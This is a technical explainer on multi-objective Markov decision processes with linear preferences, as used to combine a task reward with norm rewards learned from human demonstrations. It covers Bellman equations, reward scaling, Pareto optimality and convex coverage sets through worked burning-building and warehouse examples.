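# Combining a goal reward with learned norm rewards: multi-objective Markov decision processes with linear preferences

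## Background: an agent with a goal, and norms the goal leaves out

A multi-objective Markov decision process with linear preferences is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions and receives several separate rewards, which are combined into a single number by a weighted sum. *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peschl, 2021) uses the model to describe an agent that does a predefined job while respecting human norms. The designer writes the reward for the job in advance, and an algorithm infers the rewards for the norms from records of human behaviour. The agent then looks for the way of acting with the highest weighted total.

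### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state, and the reward function assigns a number to each such step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy from some starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions it passes through.

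Peschl's master's thesis, *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (2021), illustrates the idea with a burning building. There are four states and two actions. From the starting state, the agent can pick up a valuable object, which takes it to a second state. There it can leave the building, which ends the run, or press on. Pressing on may return it to the start, where it can collect another object, or trap it in a burning room, which carries a negative reward. Suppose, for illustration, that collecting an object earns +1, the burning room gives a reward of −4 and ends the run, pressing on leads back to the start 80% of the time, and all other steps earn 0.

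The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that collects an object, makes it back, collects a second one and leaves has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 = 1.81. Because outcomes are partly random, the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average return over the trajectories it might produce. The value function V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s. It satisfies a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

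The recursion solves the example. A policy of leaving after the first object has a value of 1 at the start. For a policy of always pressing on, V(start) = 1 + 0.9·V(second) and V(second) = 0.8·0.9·V(start) − 0.2·4, which gives V(start) ≈ 0.80, so leaving is better. If the penalty for the burning room is 2 instead of 4, the value of pressing on rises to about 1.82, and the best policy is to keep going back for more until the fire traps the agent. The best policy changes when the penalty crosses 3.6, even though the building stays the same. Policies that choose between the two actions at random can be ignored, because an MDP with a single additive reward always has an optimal policy that takes the same action every time the agent is in the same state (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*).

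In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent searches for a good policy by trial and error, typically without knowing the transition probabilities. It acts, observes the rewards, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Peschl's experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that trains a neural network as the policy and limits how much each update can change the policy.

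### What a task reward leaves out

For a fixed environment and discount factor, the reward function alone determines which policies are optimal, so anything the designer forgot to include in it has no influence on the result. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) mentions an agent that robs a pharmacy to get a drug, and another that passes an injured person because its task is to minimise travelling time. Both agents have found a good solution to the problem defined by their reward function, so neither has malfunctioned.

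Wu and Lin also built a small test of this kind. A robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 cells to reach some milk in the opposite corner. It earns 20 for the milk and loses 1 for every other step. The room also contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Entering a baby's cell comforts a crying baby and hurts a quiet one, but neither event changes the reward. The 48,620 shortest routes to the milk therefore all earn the same score, including those that hurt babies. In a case like this, repairing the omission interferes fairly little with the goal, because a robot may be able to behave well without taking a longer route.

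The burning warehouse, Peschl's own test environment, is harder because the goal and the norm compete for the same time. In the thesis version, a robot moves on a 6 by 6 grid and earns 0.1 for each step on the tile with the fire extinguisher, in the bottom right corner. Lost workers stand at random positions and can escape only if the robot picks them up. An episode lasts 75 steps. No cell is more than ten moves from the corner, so a robot that maximises this reward walks there and stays for roughly 65 steps or more, leaving the workers where they are. Rescues earn no reward, and the robot forgoes 0.1 for every step it spends on one.

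The details vary between publications. In the original two-page paper, the rewarded tile could stand for any primary task, such as calling the fire department. The workers wander, the robot rescues them by moving onto their positions, and an episode lasts 100 steps. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) reuses the thesis version with six lost people under the name *Emergency*.

Peschl concedes that in the warehouse a designer could add the missing term to the reward by hand, by rewarding the robot for each person saved. The example leaves this option out so that it can represent cases where it really is impossible. Wu and Lin give two reasons to expect such cases to be common. A designer would have to list every situation that raises an ethical question, and for a robot that shops in a supermarket that already includes lost children, elderly people in need of help and wet floors.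 What is right also depends on the circumstances, so a rule that suits one situation may be wrong in another. Even a complete list would need a weight for each item, and a weight that is somewhat too low can reverse the agent's behaviour, as the example with the burning room showed.

Another remedy is to learn the whole reward from people instead of writing it by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function from observed behaviour. But recording many people doing the agent's exact task is expensive, and they may do it badly, in which case the agent also learns their mistakes. Peschl adds that learning from demonstrations gives up much of what makes RL useful. His example is move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. IRL alone would be unlikely to produce such a move unless it were already prominent in the demonstrations.

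The designer therefore combines the two, keeping a written reward for the goal, where strong optimisation is welcome, and using human behaviour only to learn norms. The demonstrations then don't need to show the goal at all. In the warehouse, Peschl supplies ten demonstrations in which the demonstrator mostly heads for the lost workers and neglects the goal tile.

### What "norm" means here

In research on this model, a norm is a regularity in what the demonstrators do that is easy to see in data on human decisions but very hard to specify formally. Besides rescuing workers, the norms in the experiments of Peschl and colleagues include helping people in need of support, cleaning dirty tiles and not stepping on vases. This sense of the word is more behavioural than the one used in law and ethics, where a norm is a standard of what people ought to do and remains one when people break it.

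A drawback of this definition is that the data alone are not enough to tell a norm from a habit. If every driver in the recordings speeds, then speeding is a regularity too. Researchers deal with this by making assumptions. Peschl assumes that the demonstrations satisfy the norms and that the norms are consistent with one another, though he acknowledges that they may not be consistent in practice. Wu and Lin assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever the person is trying to achieve. They therefore want data from people with many different aims, or no apparent aim, so that the peculiarities of any one activity matter less. They also limit their claims to ethical decisions that do not depend on the agent's goal, such as helping the injured.

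Researchers also use the term loosely in their experiments. In their systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found that some studies of norm learning seem to be about preferences rather than anything with moral force. In one, a robot chef learns to cook meals its owner will like.

The model addresses how to encode norms in an agent, not which norms to encode. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* calls the choice of norms the normative part of the alignment problem (the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values). Peschl and colleagues say that technical methods cannot on their own decide which values an agent should have, but they hope that a method that can learn and trade off several conflicting values will ease the difficulty. It may, but someone must still choose the demonstrators and set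 the weights, and those choices largely determine whose norms the agent follows. Vishwanath and colleagues found that most of the algorithms they reviewed came without an explicit statement of who decides right and wrong.

The two questions are also linked, because a designer who chooses to maximise a sum of rewards already leans towards one family of moral theories. Peschl points out that maximising an expected sum of rewards is closely connected to act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. This may make it harder to encode deontological constraints, which forbid certain acts even when breaking the rule would do more good.

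### Where the formulation comes from

The mathematical framework is older than its use for norms. In their survey, Roijers and colleagues define a multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) as an MDP with a vector of rewards, one for each objective, in place of a single number. They set it against the reward hypothesis of the RL researcher Richard Sutton, according to which maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal can express all goals and purposes. Roijers and colleagues accept that one can often collapse several objectives into one, but they describe three situations in which this is impossible, impractical or unwise:

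- The weights may be unknown when training takes place. A transport authority that must balance delays against pollution may face a price for pollution credits that changes daily, and it cannot compute a new plan every morning.
- The people in charge may be unable to state their weights at all, for instance when a committee has to compare a faster train line with the loss of a beautiful view. They may find it much easier to choose from a set of actual alternatives.
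- The weights may be known while the rule for combining the objectives is nonlinear, in which case the standard solution methods can fail.

Peschl treats the situation of the committee as the relevant one for norms.

Two lines of work then connected this framework to machine ethics. On the conceptual side, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, observed that ethical, legal and safety-based proposals for constraining AI all require decisions that account for several factors that may conflict. Vamplew and Foale (2021) later argued more generally for vector-valued rewards, in reply to the hypothesis that a scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence.

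Wu and Lin's "ethics shaping" uses pooled human data to estimate what people would do in each state, then compares that estimate with the agent's current policy. If the agent is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the task reward. If the agent neglects an action that people strongly favour, the algorithm adds a bonus. Both corrections grow with the difference between the two policies, and the designer sets a separate coefficient for each. Noothigattu and colleagues followed in 2019 with "policy orchestration", which modifies the agent's policy rather than its reward. They tried it on a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical. Peschl presents his 2021 paper as a direct extension of both methods to deep RL, which uses neural networks and so removes the need for hand-crafted descriptions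 of the state. The paper also casts the problem as a MOMDP with linear preferences.

By 2024 the multi-objective view had become common. Vishwanath and colleagues searched seven databases for work on RL and machine ethics published before January 2024 and found 605 results. They say in one place that they kept 62 and in another that they kept 48, so percentages would be unreliable. They list 13 works under multi-objective RL, 14 under ordinary RL, seven under inverse RL and three under constrained or safe RL, with a few more in other categories and some overlap. The idea is probably more widespread than these counts suggest, because Wu and Lin appear under ordinary RL although their method adds an ethical term to a task reward, and Peschl's 2021 paper appears under inverse RL. The reviewers call one trend "Ethical RL is Multi-Objective RL", because so many studies add an ethical reward signal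 to the rewards for profit or efficiency. They advise researchers to take it as established that multi-objective and constrained methods can produce much ethical behaviour, and to focus on how objectives and constraints should represent ethics.

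## The model: a vector of rewards and a vector of weights

Peschl defines the model as a tuple of five items, (S, A, P, r, λ):

- S is the set of states and A is the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- r(s, a) is the reward vector, a list of d numbers with one number for each objective.
- λ is the preference vector, a list of d weights, one for each component of the reward.

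The agent looks for a policy π that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ λᵀr(sₜ, aₜ)]

The sum runs over the steps from t = 0 to a last step. Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over the trajectories that π produces. The expression λᵀr means the weighted sum λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λ_d r_d. Replacing a reward vector with such a sum is called linear scalarisation.

With one goal and one norm, the goal has weight 1 − w and the norm has weight w, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of (1 − w)·r_goal + w·r_norm. In the burning warehouse, a step on the goal tile earns a goal reward of 0.1. Suppose each rescue earned a norm reward of 1. At w = 0.1, a step on the tile would add 0.09 to the total and a rescue would add 0.1, so the robot should give up one step on the tile to save a worker, but not two steps.

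The designer writes the goal components of r, and an algorithm learns the norm components. In his thesis, Peschl writes the vector as one primary reward and one normative reward, and splits the normative reward into several components when the demonstrators hold different values. He also has to assume that there is a norm reward such that an agent maximising it would behave as the norm requires.

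Peschl's tuple omits the discount factor γ, which appears only in the objective, and the distribution of starting states, which doesn't appear at all, although the expectation depends on it. Newer definitions, such as those in *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) and *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), include both. They also require γ < 1, which keeps the total reward finite when a run never ends. Peschl allows γ = 1, which is harmless because his runs stop after a fixed number of steps.

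A more important difference concerns the weights. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, replace the single vector λ with a set Ω of possible preference vectors and a function that turns a reward vector and a preference into one number. They use the term "linear preferences" when that function is a weighted sum. Their agent has to find a good policy for every vector in Ω, whereas an agent with Peschl's tuple needs only one policy. Peschl's λ can also be any list of real numbers, while *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) requires weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. The stricter rule excludes nothing useful here, since a negative weight on a norm would reward the agent for breaking it.

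### Summing first or summing last

There are two natural ways to score a policy in this model. One is to combine the rewards at every step and then take the expected return of the combined reward. The other is to keep a separate expected return for each component and combine them at the end. The separate returns form the value vector J(π), and both methods give the same number:

E[Σ γᵗ λᵀr(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ (λ₁r₁(sₜ, aₜ) + … + λ_d r_d(sₜ, aₜ))]

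= λ₁E[Σ γᵗ r₁(sₜ, aₜ)] + … + λ_d E[Σ γᵗ r_d(sₜ, aₜ)]

= λᵀJ(π)

The second line holds because the weights are constant, expectation is linear, and all components have the same γ. If the goal and the norm had different discount factors, the weighted total would not be the discounted return of a single summed reward.

Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, describes a third option, combining the components of each trajectory's return and then averaging over trajectories. He notes that all three options lead to the same solutions when the combining function is linear, but generally to different ones otherwise.

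The same agreement holds state by state. Let v(s) be the vector of expected returns when the agent starts in state s and follows π. It satisfies a Bellman equation with vectors in place of numbers:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]

The inner sum runs over the possible next states s′. Multiplying both sides by λᵀ, and writing V(s) for λᵀv(s), gives the ordinary scalar equation:

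V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [λᵀr(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The burning building example illustrates both equations. Its single reward can be split into two components with weights (1, 4), where the first is 1 for each object collected and the second is −1 for entering the burning room. For the policy of always pressing on, the first component satisfies v₁ = 1 + 0.9·0.8·0.9·v₁ at the start, so v₁ ≈ 2.84. The second satisfies v₂ = 0.9·(0.8·0.9·v₂ − 0.2), so v₂ ≈ −0.51. The weighted sum is 2.84 − 4·0.51 ≈ 0.80, the same value as before. Leaving after the first object has the value vector (1, 0). These vectors can be reused for any penalty p, whereas the scalar calculation had to be repeated for each one. Pressing on is worth 2.84 − 0.51p and leaving is worth 1, so the two are equal at p ≈ 3.6.

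### Reduction to an ordinary MDP

Once λ is fixed, the designer can define a scalar reward R(s, a) = λᵀr(s, a) and forget the vector. The result is a standard MDP, as Yang and colleagues observe. Its best achievable values V* satisfy

V*(s) = maxₐ [λᵀr(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)]

This equation has no direct counterpart for vectors, because taking a maximum requires ranking them. Neither of the vectors (2.84, −0.51) and (1, 0) is larger than the other without weights. Weng regards this incomparability as the main difficulty of the multi-objective setting, and a fixed λ removes it.

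Standard MDP methods therefore work without modification. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, they can use value iteration, which applies the equation above repeatedly until the values converge. If not, they can train the agent with an RL algorithm such as PPO, using the weighted sum as the reward.

The equation for V* also shows why an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1 has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, with one fixed action for each state. If we insert any two guesses at the values into the right-hand side of the equation, the largest difference between the results is at most γ times the largest difference between the guesses. Repeating this step therefore converges to a single solution from any first guess. In each state at least one action attains the maximum, and an agent that always takes such an action is optimal.

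Peschl's experiments differ from this textbook case in several ways. One is that episodes have a fixed length, so the best action can depend on how much time remains. A robot with three steps left shouldn't set off towards a worker who is five steps away. A stationary optimal policy is guaranteed only if the state includes the number of steps left.

In the 2021 paper's objective, Peschl also subtracts log π(a | s) from the learned norm reward. The added term, −log π(a | s), is larger for actions the policy rarely takes. It rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, so the best policy will usually not be deterministic. Unlike an ordinary reward, the term depends on the policy itself.

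The 2021 algorithm updates the norm reward while the agent trains, so the agent's MDP keeps changing. In the thesis, Peschl learns the norm reward first and then trains a new policy on the weighted sum, which makes the second stage an ordinary RL problem.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every policy's score by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Weights of (1, 4) and (0.2, 0.8) are therefore equivalent. Because only the ratios between weights matter, a single number w is enough for one goal and one norm. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) expresses this geometrically by extending the set of admissible weight vectors to a cone that contains all their positive multiples.

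Dividing the weights by 1 − w turns the combined reward into r_goal + β·r_norm, with β = w/(1 − w). At w = 0.1, β is 1/9, and at w = 0.5 it is 1. Peschl's thesis uses this form, together with the extra randomness term, to interpret the norm part as a regulariser. The agent maximises the goal reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for departing from the behaviour that the learned norm reward favours.

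Rescaling a single component changes its effective weight. If the norm reward becomes ten times larger while w stays at 0.1, the agent behaves as if the original norm reward had a weight of 1/(0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.53. A designer who knows about the change can undo it by dividing the weight by ten. With a learned norm reward, the designer doesn't know the scale in advance, so a value of w means little on its own.

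Adding a constant to the reward at every step can also change which policy is optimal. Over a run of N steps, a constant b adds b(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹) to the return. If all runs have the same length, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays the same. If the agent can influence the length, a positive constant favours long runs and a negative one favours short runs.

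In the burning building with a penalty of 4, leaving after the first object is worth 1 and pressing on is worth about 0.80. Adding 0.1 to the reward at each step raises the value of leaving, which takes two steps, to 1.19. Pressing on takes longer on average, so its value rises more, to about 1.34. The agent now keeps going back into the fire, even though the extra reward doesn't depend on objects or danger.

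A learning method can add such an offset to the reward it learns without anyone intending it. Peschl keeps his warehouse episodes at a fixed length to avoid learning a biased reward from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the IRL method that produces his norm reward.

Adding γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where h is any function of the state, doesn't change the ranking of policies, even when runs differ in length. In the discounted sum, the added terms cancel except for −h(s₀), and no policy can influence the starting state s₀. This requires h to be zero wherever a run ends, or the run to go on forever with γ below 1 and h bounded. The network that represents Peschl's norm reward has a part of exactly this form, so two learned rewards can look quite different and still favour the same behaviour.

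### Is the vector redundant?

If the designer knows λ, the weighted sum of the rewards contains everything the agent needs. The problem then reduces to an ordinary MDP, and calling it multi-objective seems to add only notation.

The reward hypothesis supports the objection, and so does a stronger claim by Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021). In *Reward is enough*, they propose that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, language and social intelligence, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their reward is a single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised formulation and prefer to solve the general problem because its solution would also cover the special cases.

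Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that scalar rewards are the special case, since a scalar is a vector with one component. They also argue that scalar rewards limit what an agent can aim for, because a linear weighting can never select some of the possible compromises between objectives, and a scalar cannot represent every kind of preference. For example, it cannot represent a lexicographic ordering, which ranks outcomes by one objective and uses the next only to break ties.

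However, this argument is also an objection to the model with linear preferences, so it does not justify using a vector there. Because the agent maximises a weighted sum, it has exactly the same optimal policies as an agent that receives the sum directly, as long as λ stays fixed. It therefore has the same limitations, and Silver and colleagues are right about what the model can express.

The safety argument has a similar weakness. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for each round pebble it collects, and that might go on to study tides, persuade people to help and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues note that this closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system enslaves humanity to make as many paperclips as possible. But the danger comes from the norms that the pebble reward leaves out. A scalar reward that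 included them with the right weights would produce the same behaviour as the corresponding vector.

The earlier objection that reward maximisation tends towards judging acts by their consequences applies to both scalar and vector rewards. Dargasz (2025) also raises it in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. In her example, a robot delivering a package must avoid pushing people off a narrow bridge and must rescue anyone who falls into the water. Even if these duties have their own reward components, the weighted sum still trades them off against the delivery at a rate set by λ, so they don't become obligations.

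### What separate components are good for

The better case for the vector is practical. Peschl's demonstrators could neglect the goal only because he learned the norm reward separately. Learning the combined reward directly would require demonstrations that already strike the right balance between goal and norm. Learning the rewards separately also helps when there are several groups of demonstrators. Peschl and colleagues observe that methods that learn a single reward model make it hard to trade off different experts' reward functions, and their method learns these functions separately before combining them.

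Separate components also let a designer revise the weights. The objection depends on λ being known and final, but people often change their minds once they see what the agent does. A designer who has stored the value vectors of a few policies can compare them under new weights with a little arithmetic, as with the penalties in the burning building. This finds the best of the stored policies, though some other policy may be better. An agent that has seen only the sum cannot make this comparison, because many pairs of goal and norm rewards give the same total.

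Yang and colleagues train one neural network that takes the weights as an input. One of their examples is a virtual assistant whose users may want either brief or informative answers. After training, the network is meant to produce a suitable policy for any weights a user supplies, or to infer the weights from a few trials. Peschl and colleagues instead keep a probability distribution over the weights and refine it by asking people for their preferences. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* adds an outer decision process that learns when to change the weights as the situation changes.

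The remaining advantage is that goal and norm performance can be reported separately. According to Vamplew and colleagues, when a single-objective agent makes a bad decision, an investigator can learn only what the agent perceived and that its action maximised its reward. With separate components, the investigator can also ask which trade-off the agent made and what it would have done under different weights. They propose a cycle in which an overseer reviews the outcomes and adjusts the weights, retrains the agent or adds a missing objective. They consider this especially important because the engineers who build systems such as self-driving cars are usually not ethicists or lawyers, and others will have to judge the trade-offs.

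Learned norms weaken this advantage. Peschl acknowledges that people can interpret the values of a learned reward only by comparing them with one another, so a norm return of 40 doesn't show how well the agent treated anyone. In the warehouse he reports the number of people saved, which he can count because he already knows what the norm is. When nobody can write the norm down, people need another way to check whether the agent respects it, such as watching what it does.

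## How a weighted sum chooses between policies

Keeping separate returns for the goal and the norm makes it possible to rule out some policies before anyone has chosen a weight. Suppose a robot can follow one of four policies, with these expected returns:

| Policy | Goal return | Norm return | Weighted score | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10w | w is below 1/3 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 7 − w | w is between 1/3 and 5/7 |
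| C | 2 | 8 | 2 + 6w | w is above 5/7 |
| D | 4 | 6.8 | 4 + 2.8w | never |

A ignores the norm, C gives up most of the goal, and B and D are compromises.

### Pareto optimality and the convex coverage set

One policy dominates another if its expected return is at least as high in every component and higher in at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the value vectors of the Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front. If A, B, C and D are the only options, all four are Pareto-optimal. D, for example, has a higher norm return than A and B and a higher goal return than C. A fifth policy with value vector (6, 5) would not be Pareto-optimal, because B has higher returns in both components. Roijers and colleagues point out that discarding dominated policies requires knowing only that the user prefers more of any one return when the others stay the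 same.

If both weights are positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. If one weight is zero, a dominated policy can tie for the highest sum. For example, at w = 0, A ties with a policy worth (10, −5) because the norm no longer counts.

D is Pareto-optimal, but no choice of weights makes it the best. The Pareto-optimal policies that are best for at least one choice of weights form the convex coverage set (CCS), which here consists of A, B and C. Roijers and colleagues instead call the set of all policies that are best for some weights the convex hull, and define a CCS as any subset of it that still contains a best policy for every choice of weights. The distinction matters only when policies tie.

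### Critical weights

The weighted scores can be plotted on a graph with w on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis. Each policy is a straight line from its goal return at w = 0 to its norm return at w = 1. The line for A falls steeply from 10 to 0, while the line for B is almost flat, going from 7 to 6. C rises from 2 to 8 and D from 4 to 6.8.

At each weight w, the best available score is given by the highest line. It falls along A's line to 6.67 at w = 1/3 and along B's line to 6.29 at w = 5/7, then rises along C's line to 8. D's line is always below this maximum and comes closest at w = 5/7, where D scores 6.

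This upper edge is convex, meaning that it only bends upwards. The slope of each line is the norm return minus the goal return, which is −10 for A, −1 for B and 6 for C. As w increases, one line can overtake another only if it has the larger slope, so the slope of the upper edge never decreases. The edge is also piecewise linear, because it consists of parts of finitely many lines. Both properties hold for any MDP with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1. Although such an MDP has infinitely many randomised policies, finitely many lines are enough to form the edge, because there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies and, for each w, at least one of these is optimal.

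The critical weights are the values of w at which the best policy changes. Raising w from 0.33 to 0.34 takes the norm return from 0 to 6, but raising it further to 0.71 has no effect on the robot. A designer who tried only 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 would see only A and C and might conclude that no good compromise existed. In large problems the jumps can be much smaller, so that behaviour seems to change gradually. Weng notes that the number of Pareto-optimal solutions can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

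Raising the norm weight w never lowers the norm return of the best policy. If the best policy changes as w rises, the new policy has a larger difference between norm return and goal return. If its norm return were lower, its goal return would have to be lower too, and the old policy would dominate it. This result assumes exact optimisation and covers the norm only as the norm reward measures it. If training stops short of the optimum, a higher w can produce a policy with a lower norm return.

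An agent with norm weight w will give up at most w/(1 − w) units of goal return, the quantity called β above, for each unit of norm return it gains. This determines the critical weights. Moving from A to B loses the robot 3 units of goal return and gains 6 units of norm return, a loss of 0.5 per unit gained, and β reaches 0.5 at w = 1/3. Moving from B to C loses 5 and gains 2, a loss of 2.5 per unit, and β reaches 2.5 at w = 5/7. No weight makes D the best policy. Moving from B to D loses 3.75 per unit, while moving on from D to C loses only 1.67, so any agent that prefers D to B also prefers C to D.

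An algorithm can move along the front from one policy to the next instead of trying many weights. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that neighbouring deterministic policies on the front almost always differ in only one state. Their algorithm, which requires a fully known MDP, solves a single weighted problem to find a first policy, then examines the policies that differ from it in one state, keeps those on the front, and repeats the process from there. The result also means that a small change in the policy can cause a large jump in returns. In the burning building, leaving and pressing on differ only in what the agent does in the second state.

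### Why the achievable values form a convex set

So far the robot has had to commit to one of the four policies. If it can also randomise, more value vectors become available, and their shape determines what weights can select. The easiest way to see this shape is through the occupancy measure of a policy, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state:

x(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)]

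The term 1(…) equals 1 when the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. So x(s, a) is an expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less. The return in component i is then an ordinary sum over states and actions:

Jᵢ(π) = Σ x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a)

In the burning building, the policy of always pressing on collects an object 2.84 times, counted this way, and presses on 2.56 times. Each time it presses on, it has a 20% chance of a reward of −1 in the second component. This gives the value vector (2.84, −0.51) from earlier.

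The values are therefore linear in x. The possible choices of x are also simple to describe. If μ(s′) is the probability of starting in state s′, every occupancy measure satisfies

Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

for every state s′, and no x(s, a) is negative. The second sum runs over all states and actions. The equation says that each visit to a state is either the start of a run or follows from an earlier step. Conversely, any x that meets these conditions belongs to some policy, namely the one that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for that state. (In states with a total of zero, the choice makes no difference.)

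Any weighted average of two solutions to these equations is also a solution, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy. The occupancy measures therefore form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. Because the returns are linear in x, the achievable value vectors also form a convex set. If A, B, C and D are the only deterministic policies, this set is the triangle with corners A, B and C, and D lies inside it. The Pareto front consists of the edges from A to B and from B to C.

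Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the set of achievable values is convex, assuming that the objectives are expected returns from a fixed distribution of starting states, the policy can randomise, there are finitely many states and actions, and γ is below 1. Li and colleagues add that the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are all values of deterministic policies. Their proof also assumes that a run can start in any state. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, reach the same conclusion for long-run averages instead of discounted sums, provided that every stationary policy leads to a single group of states that the process keeps returning to. For runs of fixed length, as in the warehouse, the argument works if the state includes the number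 of steps left.

A shortcut called a mixture policy needs almost none of these conditions. Before each run, the agent picks one of two policies at random and follows it until the end. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2009) study this method in *Constructing stochastic mixture policies for episodic multiobjective reinforcement learning tasks*. The mixture's expected return is the average of the two policies' expected returns, weighted by the probability of picking each. By the occupancy argument, the agent can reach the same expected return without choosing in advance, by randomising in individual states.

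The probabilities may differ, though. In the burning building, an agent that tosses a fair coin before each run to choose between leaving and pressing on gets a value vector halfway between those of the two policies. If it instead tosses the coin each time it reaches the second state, it gets (1.48, −0.13), which is on the same line but only 26% of the way from leaving to pressing on. This is because the agent often leaves after a round or two, so it presses on less often.

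Because the set of achievable value vectors is convex, every Pareto-optimal value vector is optimal for some linear weights. Through any point on the edge of a convex set, one can draw a straight line that has the whole set on one side. If the point is on the Pareto front, the direction of at least one such line gives weights that are zero or positive, and no achievable point scores higher with those weights.

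### What a weighted sum misses

D is no exception to this, because it stops being Pareto-optimal once the robot can randomise. Running B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4 gives

0.6·(7, 6) + 0.4·(2, 8) = (5, 6.8)

which matches the norm return of D and has one more unit of goal return. Only neighbours on the front are worth mixing. An even mixture of A and C gives (6, 4), and B is better on both counts.

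The mixture (5, 6.8) is Pareto-optimal and has the highest score at w = 5/7, but B, C and every other mixture of the two tie with it. A solver at this weight may return any of them, and a tiny change in w makes either B or C the only best policy. A designer who wants (5, 6.8) therefore cannot get it reliably by adjusting w. Lu and colleagues observe that almost all Pareto-optimal value vectors typically require a randomised policy, while almost all weights lead to a deterministic policy at one of the corners.

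Policies like D occur even in very small MDPs. An example from Lu and colleagues has two states, and whatever the agent does, it is equally likely to stay where it is or move to the other state. Here the first reward component stands for the goal and the second for the norm. The agent chooses between rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1) in the first state and between (10, 1) and (5, 2) in the second, and γ is 0.5. Starting from the first state, the four deterministic policies have values of (12.5, 2), (10, 2.5), (6.5, 8) and (4, 8.5). None of them dominates another, but no weights make (10, 2.5) the best. It is dominated by the value (10.1, 4.4), which the agent gets by always taking (10, 1) in the second state and, in the first, taking (1, 5) with probability 0.4 and (5, 1) otherwise.

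The same example shows why a definition of Pareto optimality has to specify which starting states it considers. An agent that picks between its two actions at random in both states gets (8.25, 5.25) from the first state. Other policies do better on both objectives from that state, for instance with (8.3, 6.2), but no policy improves on the random one from both states at once. The random policy is therefore Pareto-optimal under Weng's definition, which compares policies in every state, but not under a definition based on the return from the first state.

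Papers on multi-objective learning often state without qualification that linear weights miss part of the Pareto front. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, write that trying different weights recovers only the convex hull. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, claim more broadly that scalarisation functions often fail to approximate the front accurately. Vamplew and colleagues likewise objected to scalar rewards because a linear weighting can never select some compromises.

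For deterministic policies the statement is correct, and D is an example. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) states that for randomised policies the convex hull and the Pareto front are the same set. Lu and colleagues attribute the confusion to a belief, held for more than a decade, that the values of stationary policies form an irregular shape. Peschl's thesis also warns that the front may not be convex. The same qualification applies, though the front can still be non-convex in practice because a particular neural network may not be able to represent some of the policies that would fill the gaps.

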